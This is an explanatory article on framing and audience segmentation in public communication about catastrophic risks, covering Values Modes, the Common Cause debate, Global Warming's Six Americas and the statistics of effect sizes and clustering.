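# Framing and audience segmentation in public communication about catastrophic risk

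## What frames, segments and tailored messages are

Framing is choosing how to present an issue, by its wording or by the aspects a speaker stresses. Audience segmentation is dividing a public into groups whose members share needs, values or beliefs. Advertisers, health agencies and political campaigns have long combined the two, finding the groups and then wording the message differently for each. Some people who warn about climate change, nuclear war and advanced AI do the same. These are catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on the scale of a whole society or the whole world.

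Suppose a campaign wants governments to hold fewer nuclear weapons. Its organisers write one leaflet for parents, about children going hungry after a nuclear war ruins the harvests. They write another for voters who value a strong country, about a false alarm that starts a war. They write a third for people who watch public spending, about the yearly cost of the weapons. All three leaflets can be accurate, and they all end with the same request.

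Each leaflet puts nuclear weapons in a different frame. The parents, the patriots and the taxpayers are segments, which are groups of people whom a communicator addresses together because they share needs, values or beliefs. Tailoring, also called matching, means giving each segment the message that the communicator expects to work best on it. The organisers have guessed that hunger will move parents and accidents will move patriots, but either guess could be wrong. Parents might respond just as well to the leaflet about false alarms, and then the extra printing would have been wasted.

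Market researchers sorted customers into segments to sell goods, and by the early 1990s health campaigners trying to prevent heart disease were sorting people by diet, smoking and exercise. The study of frames owes more to sociology than to market research. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), Erving Goffman used "frame" for the principles by which people organise their sense of what is going on around them. Druckman (2001) quotes this as one of several competing definitions.

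### Frames that keep the facts and frames that change the subject

Scholars do not agree on what "framing" covers. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The end of framing as we know it*, complain that the concept is less clear now than at any point in its history, and they count seven definitions in Druckman's list alone. Robert Entman's often-quoted definition, in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, is close to what campaigners do in practice. He defines framing as picking out some aspects of reality and making them stand out in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. The leaflet on false alarms fits this definition well because it presents faulty warning systems as the cause, which makes fewer missiles seem to be the remedy.

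*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of frame. This distinction is more useful because it bears on how much an experiment can prove. Equivalence frames are different wordings of the same facts. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% could say just as truthfully that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century. Brugman traces this line of work to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose best-known experiment described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost. Changing the scale can also create an equivalence frame, as when a minister quotes the price of a programme per day instead of per year.

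An emphasis frame stresses one consideration among several. The leaflets on hunger and on cost use emphasis frames, since they contain different facts about the same weapons.

When people answer differently to two equivalence frames, the wording must be the cause, because the facts are the same. Even so, Brugman notes that a speaker who chooses to say "95% safe" may be revealing an opinion, which listeners can reasonably infer. When people answer differently to two emphasis frames, they may be responding reasonably to something they had not known or thought about. About nine in ten of the frames in the political communication experiments that Brugman reviewed with a colleague were emphasis frames. Most of the evidence on framing is therefore about which facts and arguments to present, and only a small part isolates the effect of phrasing.

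### How finely to divide an audience

Age, income and region are the easiest ways to divide people, but they often work poorly. Health researchers in central California found two demographically similar groups of white, middle-income residents. People in one group sought out health information and believed that changing their habits could prevent heart disease. People in the other ate badly, drank and smoked more, and thought they were at risk but had no plan to do anything about it. A single leaflet for white, middle-income Californians would not have suited both groups.

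Many communicators prefer to sort audiences by what people need or believe. One scheme sorts people by psychological need into Settlers, Prospectors and Pioneers, while others use beliefs about the risk itself. An HIV-prevention project in Malawi sorted people into four segments by how much at risk they felt and whether they thought they could protect themselves. Researchers use "efficacy" to mean the belief that an action would reduce a risk and that one is able to take it.

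A communicator can also write messages for individuals rather than groups. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) uses "tailoring" for any method of making messages "individualized for their receivers", through personalisation, feedback and matched content. For example, a letter might give a smoker's own name, cigarettes per day and reasons for wanting to quit. Messages for a segment are much coarser, because everyone a survey classifies as a security-minded voter gets the same leaflet, including people it has misclassified. Individual letters had produced good results only inconsistently when that paper appeared, and those results do not show that a leaflet for a third of the country will outperform one leaflet for everybody.

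### Why catastrophic risks are a hard case

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people usually judge a risk from experience, emotion or imagination. Smokers, for example, know other smokers who fell ill. Human extinction, the researchers write, is "unprecedented, abstract, vast, and extremely uncertain". That description fits a war between nuclear powers or a catastrophe from advanced AI nearly as well. It fits climate change less well, because people already live through the floods and heatwaves that a warmer climate makes worse.

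People's estimates of extinction risk vary too much for a communicator to count on a shared starting point. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans in 2022 for the chance of human extinction within a century, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 20%, so a minority must have given very high figures. The median respondent said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should become society's highest priority. Many specialists would set that threshold far lower because the stakes are so great.

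Part of the gap lies in what people think is at stake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, and specialists often treat it as a category apart from other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted extinction prevented but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but allows humanity to recover. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. A warning that depends on the loss of all future generations may therefore matter much more to its author than to its readers.

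Such risks also feel remote. Psychologists call this psychological distance, meaning how far off something seems in time, place, likelihood or social closeness. One person's action also makes little difference. In Coleman and colleagues' first survey, 92% agreed that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But when they asked another 251 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each of six kinds of actor could meaningfully reduce it, governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens scored lowest, at 3.0. People are mostly pessimistic about their own influence, which is a problem for a campaign aimed at typical citizens.

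Feedback is also missing. A person who gives up smoking breathes more easily within weeks, but a person who writes to a legislator about nuclear weapons never learns whether the letter helped to prevent a war, because a year in which prevention worked looks the same as a year in which no war was coming. Campaigners also cannot count the catastrophes their leaflets averted, so they have to judge their work by what people think, say and do after reading them.

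### From belief to action

A message can change people's beliefs about a risk (whether it is real and how likely it is), their worry, their support for a policy, or their actions. It can also change the issue's salience, which is how high it ranks among the problems people think important. These effects are easy to confuse. For example, salience can be low even where concern looks high. Of the 185 Americans in Coleman and colleagues' first survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the 251 Americans in the later survey had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

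A message that changes people's beliefs does not necessarily lead them to act. Researchers have tested this link with randomised survey experiments, which assign messages by chance so that differences in the answers can be attributed to the message. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message substantially corrected people's perceptions of how far scientists agree. It raised their own belief in climate change slightly and their worry hardly at all, and it had no direct effect on their support for public action.

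Coleman and colleagues met the same obstacle with extinction. They asked some of their 1,000 participants to think first about a risk that would kill a city of one million, hoping to show how much larger extinction is. The comparison lowered the median likelihood at which people said extinction should become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare or education. In another experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the chance of a harm by its size. The lesson did not change people's priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction dropped from 12% to 5%.

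A message that improves one outcome can worsen another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel close most increased belief in it, writing a letter to a member of a future generation most increased policy support, and stirring up negative emotions most increased willingness to share climate information on social media. The researchers also planted a real tree for every page participants finished of a tedious task, screening strings of numbers. None of the 11 increased tree planting, and these three were among the four that appeared to reduce it.

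Tiredness probably caused some of that loss. The messages that cut tree planting also took the longest, and when the researchers adjusted for time, five other messages did better than no message. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Messages can still increase action. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments through an app recorded civic and political climate actions, such as joining a campaign group, at a 34% higher rate than people who did not.

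### How to read the numbers

Experimenters ask their questions on different scales, so they convert the results into an effect size, a standard measure of how much a message changed people's answers. The most common is d, the average answer of the group that saw the message minus that of the group that did not, divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's answer lies from the average). In Coleman and colleagues' city experiment, the scale for dividing resources ran from −3 to +3. The comparison group averaged 0.54, the group that had thought about the city averaged 0.64, and the standard deviation was about 1.47, so d is 0.10 / 1.47, or 0.07.

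The other common measure is r, a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and in this setting expresses how closely seeing the message goes with giving a higher answer. For two groups of equal size, the formula in R Documentation's *d_to_r {effectsize}*, the manual page of a statistics program, comes to

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of .20 therefore equals a d of about 0.4, and for small effects d is about twice r. The table also gives a more intuitive interpretation, which assumes that answers in both groups follow bell-shaped curves of the same width.

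| r | d | Share of the comparison group that scores below the average person who saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| .05 | 0.10 | 54% |
| .10 | 0.20 | 58% |
| .20 | 0.41 | 66% |
| .30 | 0.63 | 74% |

Any such figure is an estimate from a sample, and researchers usually print a 95% confidence interval beside it. If they ran the same study many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Većkalov and colleagues put the effect on people's idea of the scientific consensus at d = 0.47, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.52, so there is clearly an effect and it is moderately large. Their effect on worry was 0.05, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.10. That interval includes zero, so the message may not have changed worry at all, and it stops at 0.10, so a large effect is very unlikely. Coleman and colleagues' estimate of 0.07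 came from 1,000 participants and has a wider interval, from roughly −0.05 to 0.20, so their study could have missed a modest gain in priority. Vlasceanu and colleagues instead report 94% credible regions. Given the statistical model, the true value has a 94% chance of lying inside such a region, which is how most readers mistakenly interpret a confidence interval.

Percentage points and relative increases measure change differently. A percentage point is one step on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best message in the 63-country experiment raised belief in climate change by 2.3 percentage points. The 34% from the smartphone experiment is a relative increase, which can sound large when the starting point is low. People who received the moral arguments logged at least one civic or political action on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 days for the others.

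*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues for judging effects by their concrete consequences instead of by arbitrary labels. It holds that an r of .05, if the estimate is reliable, is very small for explaining any single event but could become consequential "in the not-very-long run". An r of .05 is equivalent to a d of 0.10, the largest increase in belief in climate change that Većkalov and colleagues' message produced. Shifts of that size could add up over many people and many repetitions if they last. An experiment that questions people only once, right after they read the message, cannot show whether they do.

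## Dividing people by need into Settlers, Prospectors and Pioneers

In the 2000s Chris Rose, a campaign consultant who had worked at Greenpeace, argued that British environmental groups were mostly reaching people like themselves. To reach everyone else, Rose recommended Values Modes, which sorts people by the psychological need that drives them most. Pat Dade and Les Higgins had developed the scheme at the market research company Cultural Dynamics. The company and its predecessors had surveyed the British public since 1973, according to Cultural Dynamics and Campaign Strategy's *Values And Voter Survey 2005* (2005), and their clients included Greenpeace, Shell, Unilever and the BBC.

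### Maslow's hierarchy as a guide for campaigners

Advocates of Values Modes explain it with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 proposal that once people have met a need, it largely stops motivating them and the next one takes over. Someone who is starving thinks about food, and someone who has eaten but lives in danger thinks about safety. Belonging comes next, then esteem, and finally self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one is capable of being. A campaigner who knows which need a person has not yet met should therefore know what kind of offer that person will notice.

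Values Modes reduces the hierarchy to three segments. In *What Makes People Tick?*, Rose describes Settlers as people with an unmet need for safety, identity or belonging. They keep things small and local, avoid risk, look to authority for direction and doubt that they can change the world. Prospectors feel secure enough and want success and the esteem of others. Pioneers have met their need for esteem and want to live by their ethics, explore ideas and connect with new people. Given the same request, a Settler will wonder whether it keeps the family safe, a Prospector whether it is fun and looks good, and a Pioneer whether it is fair.

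The Communication Initiative's *Climate Change Communications*, a summary of a 2006 report by four campaign and marketing strategists, applies this segmentation to a long-term global problem. Settlers will see it as a problem only if it soon affects their family, area or traditions, and Prospectors only if it threatens their chances of success. Only Pioneers will see it as a problem straight away. If that is right, most warnings about catastrophic risks are written in terms that suit only Pioneers.

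Rose believes that everyone starts life as a Settler, and that people who meet their needs become Prospectors and then perhaps Pioneers. That takes years, but a new habit can spread much faster, because Pioneers try it, Prospectors copy it if it looks successful, and Settlers adopt it once it seems normal. *Seven Values Strategies*, published by Rose's consultancy, Campaign Strategy, likens this to a Mexican wave, which travels round a stadium without anybody leaving their seat. Campaigners can therefore make one action attractive to each segment in turn without trying to change people's needs.

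### How a questionnaire places someone

The version of the model in use in 2007 was based on about 418 questions on how people see themselves, including "I am like a person who is at ease in most situations". Four such questions formed an attribute called Equanimity, and about 90 attributes made up a map of the population. A person's pattern of answers places them in one region of the map, which determines their segment.

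Each segment then divides into four, which gives the twelve Values Modes. Rose, Dade and Scott (2007), in *Research Into Motivating Prospectors, Settlers and Pioneers To Change Behaviours*, describe the Prospectors most fully:

- Golden Dreamers have only just stopped worrying about security. They want other people's approval and are unsure how to get it.
- Happy Followers go along with whatever is the thing to do.
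- Now People are confident, sociable and quick to take up anything fashionable.
- Tomorrow People have won most of the esteem they wanted and are starting to think there must be more to life.

Among the Pioneers, Transcenders are curious and like to experiment, while Concerned Ethicals believe that a better world needs better people. Among the Settlers, the Brave New World group wants rules and blames those in charge for not enforcing them. Rose and colleagues point out that a Concerned Ethical and a Brave New World Settler could attend the same public meeting, agree on a rule against wasting energy, and argue indefinitely about the reason for it.

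Rose and colleagues classed 20% of Britons as Settlers, 40% as Prospectors and 40% as Pioneers, with individual modes within these groups ranging from 3.1% to 13.1%. An instalment of the 2005 survey from Campaign Strategy put Pioneers at a third of the population and Prospectors at nearly half. In May 2020 Prospectors made up 39%, according to Campaign Strategy's *Values Group Changes In The UK 1973* (2020). Prospectors and Pioneers had both grown slightly since 2016, while Settlers had shrunk.

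### One request in three wordings

Suppose a council wants households to use less energy at home. The table puts together Rose's general guidance and the 2007 research.

| Segment | What the request is about | Who makes it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | A safe home, bills under control, less dependence on energy companies | A respected local figure, or a group the person already belongs to | Novelty and controversy |
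| Prospectors | A smart home improvement that saves money now and that friends will admire | A television presenter, a shop or a well-known brand | Blame, sacrifice and lectures about carbon |
| Pioneers | How one house's energy use connects to the global climate | Someone credible who invites them to help shape the project | Spin and ready-made conclusions |

All three households might buy the same insulation. Rose advises writing three separate versions, because when people discuss a single text that appeals to safety, success and ethics together, they tend to agree about the action but argue about the reason, and the argument stops them from acting. If the budget covers only one version, Rose suggests choosing something every segment will at least accept. The default is a version for Settlers, on the theory that Prospectors and Pioneers were once Settlers themselves. Children and animals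 are also safe subjects in Britain, since they appeal to all three segments.

### What people rejected in the west of England

The most detailed published example of the method in use comes from the Bristol area, where the Centre for Sustainable Energy and four local councils wanted to talk to shoppers in malls about cutting emissions at home. In spring 2007 Rose, Dade and John Scott, of the research firm Keen Scott Brand Research, reported on ten two-hour discussion groups of about eight people each. Recruiters selected participants by Values Mode, filling four groups with Now People, four with Golden Dreamers, one with Transcenders and one with Brave New World Settlers. The groups talked about climate change and then reacted to sketches of mall displays, such as a model home with 100 energy-saving devices.

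Now People did not want to hear about remote consequences, and some looked forward to nicer weather. They also rejected criticism of their cars or homes, requests to give things up, and any suggestion that they should be the first of their friends to act. High prices did not necessarily put them off. They liked solar panels, a hybrid car and the idea of a contract to make the whole house efficient, if someone else handled the hassle.

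Golden Dreamers were gloomier. They accepted that their habits were wasteful, doubted that their own efforts counted and wanted someone with power to act first. The researchers warned that blame could drive them to despair. The phrase "carbon footprint" failed completely in one group, whose members thought of carbon as black and dirty and of a footprint as a mark they didn't want on the carpet.

The Transcenders wanted to hear about the distant consequences that the Now People had dismissed, as well as the counter-arguments. They disliked marketing. They also accepted responsibility "in principle", which the researchers thought could mean that they enjoyed discussing change more than making it. The Settlers distrusted politicians, objected that insulation causes colds, and supported austerity mainly when it applied to other people. One Settler surprised the others because she had fitted solar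 panels. She wanted to be independent of the government and the electricity companies, and the climate had little to do with her decision.

A study like this is good for producing ideas, but it cannot show that tailoring works. It used only one group of Settlers and one of Pioneers. Everyone in the Settler group was retired or had children who had left home, so their worries about grandchildren could be due to their age. Keen Scott was a leading user of Values Modes and knew each group's type when running it. Nobody measured energy use afterwards.

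The participants' comments also weaken the researchers' conclusion that it is futile to treat the public as a single group. A Now Person, a Golden Dreamer and a retired Settler all said they saved electricity largely because of the bills, so one leaflet about bills might have suited all three.

The advice on Now People is awkward for communicating about catastrophes because it means leaving out the catastrophe and selling a good product. That can make sense for climate change, since a purchase can cut emissions whatever the buyer's motive. But no household product reduces the chance of a nuclear war or a disaster with advanced AI. Campaigners on those risks would need to offer Prospectors another reward, such as an enjoyable event or public credit for taking part, and would still have to explain at some point what the event was for.

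### Do needs form a ladder?

In a later debate about the method, Rose (2011) explained in *Change strategies* that the researchers surveyed people, plotted the answers and only then noticed that the largest differences matched Maslow's levels. Rose offers this as a point in the model's favour. It shows that the groups were not forced to fit the theory, but a match noticed afterwards is weaker support than a prediction made beforehand and then checked. A spread of people from the cautious to the ethically adventurous would fit several theories, including some in which people do not move up through levels of need.

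The long run of surveys also doesn't show whether individuals move from one group to another. Campaign Strategy reports that Pioneers have become more common since 1973, which would fit with people climbing towards that group as a country grows richer and safer. But Pioneers would also become more common if no adult ever changed and each generation started out with different values from its parents. Researchers would have to follow the same people for many years to tell these explanations apart. Dade also allows for movement downwards, when people consistently fail to meet their dominant need. Rose links a rise in Settlers between 2005 and 2010 to the recession, when fewer of them became Prospectors. Because the theory can explain both rises and falls, it is hard to contradict with any single survey.

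Many psychologists studying values now use a different theory, by Shalom Schwartz. *Public engagement with climate change* (Corner, Markowitz and Pidgeon, 2014), a review of research on values, summarises it. Schwartz defined a value as a guiding principle in a person's life and, with colleagues, surveyed more than 25,000 people in 44 countries. He identified 56 values and grouped them into four clusters, which form two pairs of opposites. Openness to change (independence, stimulation) is the opposite of conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-transcendence (altruism, loyalty, forgiveness) is the opposite of self-enhancement (power, ambition, pleasure). People who score high on one side of a pair tend to score low on the other.

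Cultural Dynamics has calibrated its map against Schwartz's measurements. Settlers roughly resemble people high in conservation, Prospectors people high in self-enhancement, and Pioneers people high in self-transcendence and openness. But in Schwartz's theory everyone holds all of these values and ranks them differently, while Values Modes assigns each person to one group. His theory also has no hierarchy of stages, so it doesn't require a person to pass through ambition on the way to altruism.

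Schwartz's account of how values change is only partly compatible with the ladder. *Change strategies*, a guest article on the dispute (Gallie, 2011), quotes Schwartz as saying that people typically give more weight to values they can readily attain and less to those they cannot. For most values, then, success makes people care more, whereas Maslow held that a satisfied need stops motivating them. Schwartz makes an exception for security and material comfort, which matter more to people who lack them. This exception supports the ladder's first step, from Settler to Prospector, more than its second, in which Prospectors are supposed to get enough admiration and lose interest in it. Gallie also cites Schwartz's finding that people tend to shift towards security and conformity as they age, the opposite of what the ladder predicts.

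### What outsiders can check

Cultural Dynamics sells its model. Outsiders can read the descriptions of the twelve modes, look at the map and take a ten-question test, but they can't see the underlying data. In Public Interest Research Centre's *Vision, experience, evidence*, a set of replies to an article defending Values Modes, Tom Crompton of the conservation charity WWF-UK writes that he and his colleagues repeatedly asked for the data and never received them. Without the data, nobody outside the company can test whether a different analysis of the same answers would produce three groups, five groups or a smooth spread of people with no natural gaps.

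A segmentation study can publish its questionnaire, as Poortinga and Darnton (2016) did for *Segmenting for sustainability*, which drew on interviews with 1,538 people across Wales. They built thirteen scales from 47 questions, including questions on Schwartz's values, and a standard clustering method gave six segments. They kept questions about behaviour out of the model so that they could use them to check it, and the segments did differ in what people reported doing about energy, travel, waste and water. They also wrote a 15-question version for everyday use, which put people in the correct segment 72% of the time on average, so more than a quarter would get messages meant for a different segment. Outsiders cannot calculate the same figure for the ten-question Values Modes test without the company's data.

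It is harder to judge whether the Values Modes segments predict behaviour. Campaign Strategy reports that Settlers strongly favoured Brexit, Prospectors split and most Pioneers opposed it. Age and education also separated Leave voters from Remain voters, so the segments' usefulness depends on how much they add to what a campaigner can already predict from those. For green behaviour, they may add only a little. Corner and colleagues note that values often explain only a small fraction of the differences in any one behaviour, because they influence it indirectly, through beliefs, social norms and intentions.

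Rose replies that people do the same thing for different reasons, as the woman with the solar panels did. Campaign Strategy warns against inferring values from behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means that sales figures and voting records cannot show whether the segments are real. The better test is a randomised experiment that gives some people the message written for their segment and others a message written for a different one. Researchers have run such experiments on other ways of dividing audiences, but the published support for Values Modes consists mostly of the company's own surveys, small discussion groups and practitioners' experience.

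### The quarrel with Common Cause

Crompton's main objection would stand even if the segments were accurate. Harrison, writing on marketing and climate change, notes that Crompton called Values Modes "a sophisticated technique for audience segmentation" but rejected the campaigns based on it. In 2008 WWF published a report in which Crompton argued against marketing green behaviour through self-interest and status. A longer report, *Common Cause*, followed in 2010 and gave its name to a network of campaigners.

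Common Cause divides values into extrinsic ones, such as wealth, image and status, which depend on other people's reactions, and intrinsic ones, such as community, equality and care for nature. People who put extrinsic values first tend to do less for the environment, and Kasser and Crompton (2011) write in *Change strategies* that they believe Rose and Dade accept this. The dispute is about how an appeal to status affects the person who hears it, and Crompton holds that it strengthens the value. An advertisement that presents a hybrid car as a sign of success may sell the car but leave its buyer caring slightly more about status. On this view, many such campaigns would make the public less willing to support anything that demands a sacrifice.

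Dade took the opposite view, that satisfying a need weakens it, and cited forty years of company data. Kasser, a psychologist at Knox College in Illinois, and Crompton put the question to other psychologists. They described people who follow encouragement to pursue status and money, and people who buy products that successfully display them. All eight psychologists who replied thought these people would go on caring about status, according to Common Cause Foundation's *Limitations of environmental campaigning based on values for money, image and status* (2011). Kasser and Crompton call the survey limited, and it is thin evidence because one side of the dispute ran it and it collected opinions about hypothetical people, not data on real ones.

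Rose replied that Kasser and Crompton had misrepresented the argument, since nobody claimed that buying a green car turns a Prospector into a Pioneer. Rose thought it unrealistic to expect any charity's campaign to give people enough esteem for that. Rose argued that people tend to bring their opinions into line with their actions, so the owner of a green car will come to believe that green cars are sensible and perhaps that climate change is real. Campaigners can then show politicians those opinions. Rose added that many of the studies behind Common Cause used small samples, often of students, and invited WWF to find out whether ethical arguments could move real Prospectors.

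The reply makes the ladder less important to the dispute, because if a campaign cannot satisfy a need for esteem, it matters little to campaigners whether satisfied needs fade. Crompton similarly concedes that changing how charities communicate is unlikely to have any major effect on people's values, which depend on much else in their lives. Together, these points suggest that a single status appeal does little lasting harm and a single ethical appeal does little lasting good. Some supporters of Common Cause went much further than Crompton. One view in an exchange on the University of Bath's *Where now for the environment movement?* (2018) is that a single tiny appeal to extrinsic values can undo all the work put into intrinsic ones. None of the experiments described here comes close to showing that.

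The best evidence for Crompton concerns spillover, the effect of one green action on the next. Corner and colleagues describe an experiment by Laurel Evans and others in which participants read environmental reasons for sharing car journeys, financial reasons, or both. At the end, those who had read only environmental reasons were more likely to recycle their materials than those who had read financial reasons, whether alone or with environmental ones. Other experiments have found that appeals to social justice or the natural world raise people's stated intention to support a cause more than appeals to wealth or success do.

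These results count against Rose's advice to make home energy about money alone. They do not show that the money argument made anyone more materialistic, because they concern recycling minutes later, not a change in values. Corner was also a trustee of the Public Interest Research Centre, which published the replies in support of Common Cause, though the review presents the case for each approach.

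Rose's side also has experimental support. Corner and colleagues cite a study in which an environmental label on energy-efficient light bulbs made American conservatives less likely to buy them. An appeal to intrinsic values can therefore put off people who would have responded to an appeal to cost. Rose also drew on a New York Times report from Kansas, which Crux Catalyst (2010) reposted from Rose's newsletter. Towns there cut energy use with proposals based on residents' existing concerns, without arguing about climate change. The case shows that people can act without being converted, but it doesn't show whether they would later have backed a tougher law.

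The Common Cause Foundation also disputes how many people need a status appeal. Its *Values aware journalism* (2026) reports that 74% of people in the United Kingdom say they put intrinsic values first, far more than the 40% whom Rose and colleagues counted as Pioneers. Both figures could be right. A Prospector may sincerely rank friendship above wealth in a survey and still respond more to praise than to an argument about justice. People may also give the survey answer they would like to be true, and Prospectors, by definition, care what others think of them.

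Gallie argues that the two camps disagree about how environmental problems get solved. A million status-conscious buyers of electric cars are a success to someone who expects markets to deliver the solutions, but part of the problem to someone who blames consumerism itself. Public Interest Research Centre's *A response to Tony Juniper* starts from the same point, by asking supporters of Values Modes whether they think the whole system needs to change. Crompton's worry carries more weight for nuclear weapons or advanced AI, where protection depends on governments rather than shoppers, because campaigners need people who will keep supporting a policy that brings them no personal reward.

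Corner and colleagues propose a compromise. Few people hold only one kind of value, and even materialistic people can respond to unselfish appeals under some conditions, so a campaigner could link a value the audience already puts first, such as security or freedom, to concern for other people. The car-sharing experiment suggests that careless combinations can backfire, since participants who read both financial and environmental reasons recycled less than those who read only the environmental ones. But wanting one's family to be safe is closer to caring about other families than wanting a cheaper journey is, so family safety would be a more natural starting point for a nuclear campaigner writing for Settlers.

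## Dividing people by their beliefs about a risk

A campaigner who knows that someone is a Settler knows what that person wants from life, but not whether they think the danger is real. The other main kind of segmentation groups people who give similar answers when asked how serious a risk is, how much it worries them and what they want governments to do about it. The best-known example is Global Warming's Six Americas, which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities have used to track American opinion on climate change since 2008.

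### Six groups, from Alarmed to Dismissive

Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008. The questions took about 50 minutes, so they split them into two questionnaires sent a few weeks apart. They used 36 of the answers to form groups. Some concerned beliefs, such as whether the world is warming, whether people cause it and when it will harm Americans. Others concerned involvement, such as how much respondents worried and how easily they might change their minds. The rest covered behaviour, from turning down the thermostat to contacting officials, and how much respondents wanted companies, citizens and Congress to do. Six groups came out of the analysis:

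- The Alarmed (18% of adults in 2008) are convinced that warming is real, human-caused and urgent, and they want an aggressive national response.
- The Concerned (33%) also think it a serious problem, but they do less about it themselves.
- The Cautious (19%) lean towards thinking it is a problem, without feeling that it threatens them personally.
- The Disengaged (12%) have hardly thought about it and are the likeliest to answer "don't know".
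- The Doubtful (11%) divide evenly between people who think warming is happening, people who think it isn't and people who don't know.
- The Dismissive (7%) mostly believe that it is not happening and oppose doing anything about it.

On most questions the average answer falls steadily down this list. For example, average certainty that warming is happening is 8.7, 7.9, 6.5, 5.9, 5.1 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 9. But involvement is highest at the two ends and lowest in between, according to *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, a study of Australian households. In 2008 the Dismissive had given the subject slightly more thought than the Concerned had, so a campaigner would probably be wrong to assume that the Dismissive just haven't heard the facts.

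Maibach and colleagues tested how well the groups predicted people's support for nine specific policies, such as a higher fuel-efficiency standard. Age, income, race and other demographics together explained about 1% of the differences in support. Political ideology explained 12%, and the six groups explained 41%. Adding demographics and ideology to the groups barely improved the prediction. This result is much better than any published for Values Modes, but the groups predict support partly because the 36 questions already asked how much effort the country should make against global warming. People who want a large effort will support many of the policies that require one.

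### A shorter test and a moving public

Few campaigns can ask 36 questions, so Maibach and colleagues also made a 15-question version. In 2018 the Yale and George Mason researchers published a four-question version, which asks how important global warming is to respondents personally, how worried they are about it, and how much they think it will harm them and future generations. Anyone can take it online, and organisations can upload their members' answers to find out which segment each person belongs to.

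*Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2023*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, used the short version of the survey and classified 28% of adults as Alarmed, 29% as Concerned, 15% as Cautious, 6% as Disengaged, 11% as Doubtful and 11% as Dismissive. Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal's *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* put the Alarmed at 26% a year later.

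| Survey | Alarmed | Alarmed and Concerned together | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2008 | 18% | 51% | 19% |
| 2013 | 15% | 40% | 26% |
| 2014 | 15% | 47% | 23% |
| Fall 2023 | 28% | 56% | 15% |
| Fall 2024 | 26% | 54% | 18% |

How much the public has moved depends heavily on the starting year. The 2023 edition reports that the two most worried groups had grown by 16 percentage points since 2013, while the 2024 edition reports growth of 7 points since 2014. The gain since 2008 is only 3 points, and even that is uncertain, because the researchers sorted people with 36 questions in 2008 and four later. The Alarmed grew over the whole period, but so did the Dismissive, from 7% to 11% by 2023. Together, the Cautious and the Disengaged shrank from nearly a third of the public to about a fifth.

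Large swings have also happened quickly. The Alarmed shrank sharply between autumn 2008 and late 2009, and had partly recovered by mid-2010. Maibach and colleagues suspect the causes were the recession, industry-funded denial campaigns and "Climategate", the release of climate scientists' private emails. Two surveys taken within a month of each other put the Alarmed at 13% and 14%, which gave them good reason to think the swing was real. More recently, Climate Advocacy Lab, which collects research for campaigners, recorded a fall in the Alarmed from 33% in September 2021 to 26% about a year later. Gallup's separate polls on worry about global warming, which began in 1989, show a similar trough and recovery, with 25% of Americans worried "a great deal" in 2011 and 44% in March 2026.

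### How the software finds the groups

Maibach and colleagues used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. The software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. In the 2008 results, 88% of the Alarmed but only 1% of the Dismissive agreed that people cause global warming. Someone who disagrees is therefore unlikely to be Alarmed, and 35 more answers remove most of the remaining uncertainty about which group they belong to.

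Analysts whose answers are all numbers on a scale can use a close relative, the Gaussian mixture model. They usually take these steps:

1. Standardise the answers. The analyst subtracts each question's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a question with a scale from 1 to 10 does not outweigh one with a scale from 1 to 4.
2. Reduce the answers to a few components. Many questions measure nearly the same thing. Principal component analysis replaces them with a handful of weighted sums that keep most of the differences between people. Some analysts skip this step when they have few questions.
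3. Fit the mixture, p(x) = Σ π_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k). Here x is one person's scores and p(x) is how common the model expects such scores to be. The first Σ means "add up over the groups". For group k, π_k is its share of the population, μ_k is its average scores, and Σ_k describes how widely its members spread around that average. N is the bell curve. The software starts from a random guess and adjusts these numbers until the fit stops improving. It can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so Maibach and colleagues ran their own analysis from 5,000 random starting points.
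4. Assign each person to the likeliest group. The probability that someone belongs to group k is π_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k) divided by p(x).
5. Choose the number of groups. The analyst repeats the fit with two groups, three groups and so on, and compares BIC = −2 log L + k log n, where lower is better. L is the likelihood of the answers under the model, n is the number of people, and k now means the number of quantities that the software had to estimate. Extra groups always improve the fit, and the second term charges for them.

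### Two questions, two groups

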